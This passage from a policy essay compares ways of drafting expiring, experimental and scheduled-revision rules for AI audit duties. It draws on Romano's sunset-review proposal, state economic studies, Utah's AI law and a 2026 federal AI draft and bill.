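He shares Ranchordás's view that legal certainty does not require fixed rules, provided that firms know when and how the rules may change. He compares adaptive rules to sensor-controlled traffic lights in Amsterdam. Cyclists may not know that the timing varies, but they always know what a red light means. The comparison understates the difficulty for firms, because a change in timing delays a cyclist by a few seconds, while a revised rule may make a developer's multimillion-dollar testing system useless.

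Schrepel also admits that no monitoring system can count the products that a rule stopped companies from building. Surveys of entrepreneurs and comparisons between countries can give only a rough estimate.

### One audit duty, drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers of the largest AI models to pay for independent audits from January 2028. An expiring version could read:

> A developer of a covered model shall obtain an independent audit each year. This section expires on December 31, 2030, unless the legislature reenacts it.

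An experimental version would test whether audits catch faults that developers miss:

> Until December 31, 2030, the regulator shall choose half of all new covered models at random. The developer of a chosen model shall obtain an independent audit before release. Developers shall test all other covered models themselves. By June 30, 2030, an independent evaluator shall report whether the audited models showed fewer serious faults than the other models in the six months after release.

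A version with scheduled revision would have no end date:

> A developer of a covered model shall obtain an independent audit each year. Every two years, the regulator shall review which models this section covers and how often they must be audited, and shall amend those terms or publish its reasons for keeping them. If an audit finds a serious fault, the developer shall obtain another within six months.

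The last sentence of that version is an automatic trigger, and the two-year review is planned revision.

| | Expiring | Experimental | Scheduled for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The duty ends for everyone | The lottery ends and no model needs an independent audit | The duty continues on its existing terms |
| Who decides | The legislature | The legislature, after an independent evaluation | The regulator, within limits in the statute |
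| Where the evidence comes from | Audits of all covered models, with no comparison group | A comparison of audited and unaudited models | Audit results that the regulator collects over time |
| Main cost | Protection may lapse even if the duty works | Some models go without an independent audit, and there may be too few to compare | An outdated duty may persist, and the regulator needs expert staff |

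The experimental version draws lots among models rather than developers because there are few developers. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three for auditing. Even if all three audited developers did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Drawing lots among models gives more cases to compare and spreads the burden more evenly, which helps with equal treatment. However, engineers may apply what they learn from an audited model to an unaudited one, which would make the audits look less useful than they are.

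Gersen's caveat about firms' behavior also affects the choice. In the earlier example, a developer saved money by building its own testing system only if it expected the duty to last more than four and a half years. The following thresholds assume the same odds at every decision and no discounting. Under repeated three-year terms, the developer would build the system if it thought each renewal had better than a one-in-three chance. If the legislature instead considered repealing a permanent duty every two years, the developer would build if it put the chance of repeal each time below 44 percent. An end date therefore doesn't necessarily discourage investment, but it does if firms expect the duty to lapse.

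The choice among the three versions depends mostly on what the drafter is unsure about. Expiry suits a drafter who is unsure whether the duty should exist, provided that a lapse would be tolerable. An experiment is better if the drafter is unsure whether audits work, there are enough models to compare, and leaving some without an independent audit would not be reckless. If the drafter is confident about the duty but not its details, scheduled revision keeps the protection in force while the regulator corrects the details.

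A statute can also combine these forms. The duty could be permanent while the computing threshold expires after three years. The regulator would have to set a new threshold if the legislature did not. Legislators would then have to reconsider the part most likely to become outdated, and developers could not escape the duty by blocking a vote.

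## Designing the renewal review

Before any part of a law expires, legislators need a way to learn whether it worked. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has proposed an unusually detailed procedure for doing this in financial regulation, where she thinks Congress keeps repeating the same mistake.

### The Iron Law of financial regulation

Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), describes a pattern in major US financial laws that she calls an "Iron Law":

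1. Congress acts in a crisis, before anyone has established what caused it.
2. It adopts ready-made proposals, which advocates often designed for other problems.
3. The law has flaws, because financial markets keep changing, partly in response to the law itself.
4. The flaws persist, because a repeal faces the same obstacles as any other bill.

Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. One provision requires outside auditors to attest to a company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. The drafters took it from a 1991 banking law, and she finds that nobody analyzed whether it would suit public companies of every size. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest ones.

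After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress left most of the details of financial reform to regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required agencies to write 398 rules. Four years later, they had finished 52 percent of them and had not yet proposed 24 percent.

Romano argues that financial rules go wrong because finance changes too fast for anyone to predict what a rule will do, not because the people writing them are ignorant. Central bankers negotiated the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, with more expertise and time than Congress had. She argues that the accords still made the crisis worse by encouraging banks everywhere to hold the same mortgage-related assets. Her point about unpredictability applies fairly well to AI. The evidence for the whole pattern she describes is weaker, since it consists of a few statutes that she already considered misguided.

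### Her remedy

Romano would make these laws expire after five or six years unless Congress reenacts them. The statute should also set the criteria for the review, because legislators will have turned to other concerns by then and may treat an unfocused review as a formality. For Dodd-Frank, she suggests asking whether the rules made banks more stable, whether the benefits exceeded the costs, and whether small businesses now pay more for credit.

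Congress and the president would appoint a panel of independent experts for each law. The panel would need its own budget, perhaps from a fee on the industry, and the power to obtain information from firms and agencies. Romano prefers outsiders because they would lose standing among their peers if they did an interest group's bidding. A panel would also spare legislators much of the work that exhausted them in the state reviews of the 1970s.

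The panel would recommend repeal, reenactment or revision. Congressional committees would have a fixed period to consider the recommendation, after which it would automatically go to the full House and Senate, so a committee could not prevent a vote.

Romano adapted this procedure from Stephen Breyer, who proposed it before he joined the Supreme Court. Breyer wanted a program to continue if Congress did not adopt the recommendation, because he feared that a minority could destroy a popular program by blocking its renewal. Romano keeps the expiry date but suggests limiting debate so that senators cannot filibuster. Limiting debate addresses only part of Breyer's concern, since one house or the president could still stop the renewal.

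Romano is less convincing on unfinished rules. If an agency has not put a rule into effect by the time of the review, Congress could postpone the review, but Romano thinks it could also take the delay as a sign that the rule was a bad idea. She reasons that agencies want to avoid criticism from Congress, so they don't want to be late. But she also attributes much of Dodd-Frank's slow progress to intensive lobbying, and firms would have another reason to delay a rule if they expected Congress to count the delay against it.

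Romano's later paper with the ecologist Simon Levin, "Sunsetting as an Adaptive Strategy" (2021), treats expiry dates as a way for law to adapt when its environment keeps changing.

### Exemptions as experiments

A review panel learns more if some firms have operated under different rules. Romano would therefore let firms apply for exemptions. An agency would grant an exemption if it did little harm to the law's purpose, and would have to accept or rebut an independent expert's analysis of the request. The agency would monitor the exempt firms and extend successful exemptions to other firms.

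The firms that apply will tend to be those for which the rule is most expensive, which creates the same kind of bias as recruiting volunteers for Ranchordás's experiments. Romano doubts that choosing firms by lot is often politically possible, because the chosen firms would have lower costs than their competitors. She expects the panel to correct for the bias instead, which is difficult when the rule covers only a handful of firms, as with the largest AI developers.

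Even a good experiment may not settle whether to keep a rule. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission ran a randomized test of looser limits on short selling, which is a bet that a share's price will fall. The results led the commission to repeal one of the limits in 2007. After the financial crisis, it brought back a narrower version under pressure from opponents of the repeal.

### Coffee's objection

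John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, attacked Romano's proposal in "The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank" (2012). As Romano reports his argument, investors are usually too scattered to match the financial industry's lobbying, and a crisis gives them a rare chance to win. A review several years later, after the public had lost interest, would give the industry a second chance to weaken the law. Coffee thinks reform depends on the same alarm that Gersen worries will lead to overreaction. He adds that agencies soften the excessive parts of crisis laws anyway, so the greater danger is too little regulation.

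Romano replies that the industry's opponents are organized too. Labor unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in calm years as well as in crises, and businesses often disagree among themselves, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She also finds Coffee inconsistent, because he expects agencies both to give in to industry and to correct bad laws sensibly. If industry does dominate the agencies, she would rather the debate took place in public hearings before Congress.

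Romano's point about hearings is a good one, but an expiring law still lets the industry win by blocking the renewal. Romano welcomes this "second chance" for the affected parties because she expects them to lobby less fiercely over a law that Congress must revisit. Her claim about organized opponents has some support in AI policy. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed the federal AI draft of June 2026. But they objected because it would displace state laws, and they might not work as hard to renew a technical audit duty.

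Coffee also complained that Romano had no empirical evidence that sunset reviews work. Romano pointed to studies of state reviews that found they had closed some minor agencies and improved others, but she conceded that this research was limited and mostly qualitative.

### What happened to state economies

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt attempted a quantitative test in "An Iridescent Sunset" (2025), using data on US states from 1963 to 2022. They distinguished three types of sunset:

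- agency-based, which applies to whole agencies
- rule-based, which applies to individual regulations
- executive-led, in which a governor orders the expiry or review of rules

They studied the effect on real economic output per person. They used a "difference-in-differences" analysis to compare how output changed in states that adopted sunset laws and in other states over the same years. For single states, they compared the adopter with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before adoption.

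The Cicero Institute's *New Research* estimates that agency-based sunsets raise output per person by 27 to 60 percent over time, which is a very large effect. Tennessee, which adopted rule-based sunsets in 1991, gained about $3,000 per person relative to its synthetic control. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's executive-led reset was too recent to evaluate fully.

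Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for state policies of this kind. His summary for the Archbridge Institute is more cautious. He estimates an average gain of about 27 percent, or $9,000 per person, within ten years. The estimate falls considerably when the analysis excludes states without a close match, and the effects are negative for some groups of adopters.

Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A gain of 27 percent in ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would more than double the usual growth of US output per person. State reviews that mostly closed minor agencies could hardly have done that. Many early adopters were probably growing faster for other reasons, which would also explain why closer matching shrinks the effect.

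Quandt concludes that sunsets work when the threat of expiry is credible. He recommends requiring an affirmative vote for each renewal, avoiding automatic extensions and paying to measure results. In Tennessee, new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and he credits this strictness for the state's economic gain. That is a reasonable interpretation of one state, but it does not separate the effect of credibility from everything else that happened there. Economic output also cannot show whether a legislature was right to keep a safety rule. Romano's criteria, which measure what a particular law was meant to achieve, are a better model for an AI statute.

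### Utah's one-year term

Utah has already renewed an AI law with an end date. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, SB 149, took effect on May 1, 2024, and was set to be repealed on May 1, 2025. The Act required businesses to tell people, when asked, that they were interacting with generative AI, and licensed professionals to disclose this without being asked. It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox called the "learning laboratory".

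In March 2025 the legislature passed SB 332, which moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027. As part of the renewal, a companion bill, SB 226, narrowed the disclosure duties so that licensed professionals had to volunteer the information only in "high-risk" interactions.

The review behind the renewal was modest. The new office had to report to a legislative committee every year, and its early work focused on mental health chatbots, which the legislature regulated in a separate law in 2025. The session ended about ten months after the Act took effect, too soon for much evidence about whether disclosure helped anyone. The office's own existence also depended on the renewal. The Great American AI Act would create similar problems on a larger scale.

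### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would displace state laws on the development of AI models and impose federal duties on developers in return. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft borrows heavily from state laws in California and New York. This borrowing resembles the second step of Romano's pattern, except that the states wrote those laws for the same problem.

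The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center in the Commerce Department, would license private organizations to audit the largest developers twice a year. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026), an article from the Canary Institute, points out that the audits have the same structure as those under Sarbanes-Oxley. The developer writes its own safety plan, and the auditor checks whether the plan is adequate and whether the developer follows it.

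The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives an end date only for the preemption of state law. Analyses by DLA Piper, the Cato Institute and the Canary Institute show that much more of the draft would expire.

| Part of the draft | After three years | Who gains from a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws on AI development | Ends unless Congress renews it | State legislatures and their allies |
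| Duties to publish safety plans and model reports, and to report serious incidents | End unless Congress renews them | Developers, unless state duties replace them |
| Independent audits of the largest developers | End unless Congress renews them | The developers that pay for them |
| CAISI's powers under the Act | End | Developers that want less scrutiny |
| Duty to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models | Ends | The developers that must provide access |
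| Protection for whistleblowers | Continues | |
| Law on sharing information about cyber threats | Continues until September 30, 2035 | |

If everything in the first three rows lapsed together, developers would still face regulation, because state laws that the Act had displaced could generally apply again, provided the states had kept them. Developers would do best if Congress renewed the preemption and let the duties end. The Canary Institute article warns of a similar outcome in court, where judges might strike down the duties and leave the preemption in place. It proposes a clause that would void all the linked parts if one were struck down. A drafter should link the duties and the preemption at renewal as well.

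### Evidence for the 2029 decision

The Canary Institute article's prediction that Congress will renegotiate with three years of audit reports is too optimistic. According to the Cato Institute, audits would begin a year after the bill's passage, so developers would complete about four rounds before the Act expired. If CAISI finished its licensing rules a year late, developers would complete only about two rounds. Such a delay is quite likely, given Dodd-Frank's record.

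CAISI would receive those audits and the incident reports, and would test models itself. It would hold most of the evidence for the renewal review, but its staff might start leaving as the deadline approached. The center already exists without a statute and might survive a lapse in a smaller form, but it would lose its power to license auditors. CAISI would also have a stake in whether the law is renewed, so by Bennear and Wiener's reasoning an outside body should judge whether the law is still relevant. State attorneys general could opt to receive the audit reports, but they have a stake in ending the preemption.

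A separate Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a five-year term, no regulatory powers and a budget of $20 million a year. The Canary Institute article calls it absurd that this stopgap center would outlive the full version. But for a renewal review, an evaluator that lasts two years longer than the law is an advantage. The bill's weakness is that the center would depend on information developers volunteered.

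### Stability and the states

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly likes the draft but worries that Congress would build a complex system and then expose it to "volatile political winds" by winding down most of it after three years. Romano answers this kind of worry for finance by noting that Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission with an end date, and derivatives trading still developed quickly under the agency. She adds that financial firms, unlike drug companies, rarely plan many years ahead.

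Her answer doesn't fully address Cato's concern. CAISI would have to recruit scarce technical experts, and private auditors would have to build testing teams for a market with perhaps two guaranteed years of business. Both would find this easier under Romano's term of five or six years, but the states would lose their powers for longer.

Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), defends the end date on preemption as a way of forcing Congress to stay engaged. It stresses that states could still regulate how people use AI and that their attorneys general could enforce the federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the states would give up too much. He expects courts to read the preemption broadly enough to cover parts of existing laws in Texas and Colorado. He is more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to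 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. The speed of the technology is the usual reason for a short term, but it also makes three years without new state laws riskier.

Bullock considers the draft's federal safety framework the best yet introduced, but he would not pass it with this preemption. He also fears that Congress might leave the 2026 framework in place indefinitely. An end date reduces that danger only if Congress does more than extend the framework when the date arrives.

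### From the draft to a bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft on July 23, 2026, as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will die when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promises a uniform national standard but mentions no end date, so the draft's three-year terms may not have carried over.

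Under a new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year and the thresholds for coverage every two years. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a model below the computing threshold proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another act to bring it under the law.

A renewal clause for a statute like the June draft could deal with several of these problems at once:

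> The developer duties, the audits and the preemption of state law expire together three years after the evaluator receives the first audit reports or five years after enactment, whichever comes first. At least one year before expiry, a panel of independent experts must report whether the audits found serious faults that developers had missed, whether developers corrected them, and what the audits cost. Each house must vote within six months on a bill to carry out the panel's recommendation. The evaluator must keep its staff, records and power to obtain information until one year after expiry.

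Starting the term with the first reports protects the review from late rules, and the five-year limit prevents delay from extending the preemption indefinitely. Developers that held up the audits would also weaken the case for renewing the preemption they want. A later Congress could still separate the parts, because no statute can bind it, but it would have to do so openly in a new bill.
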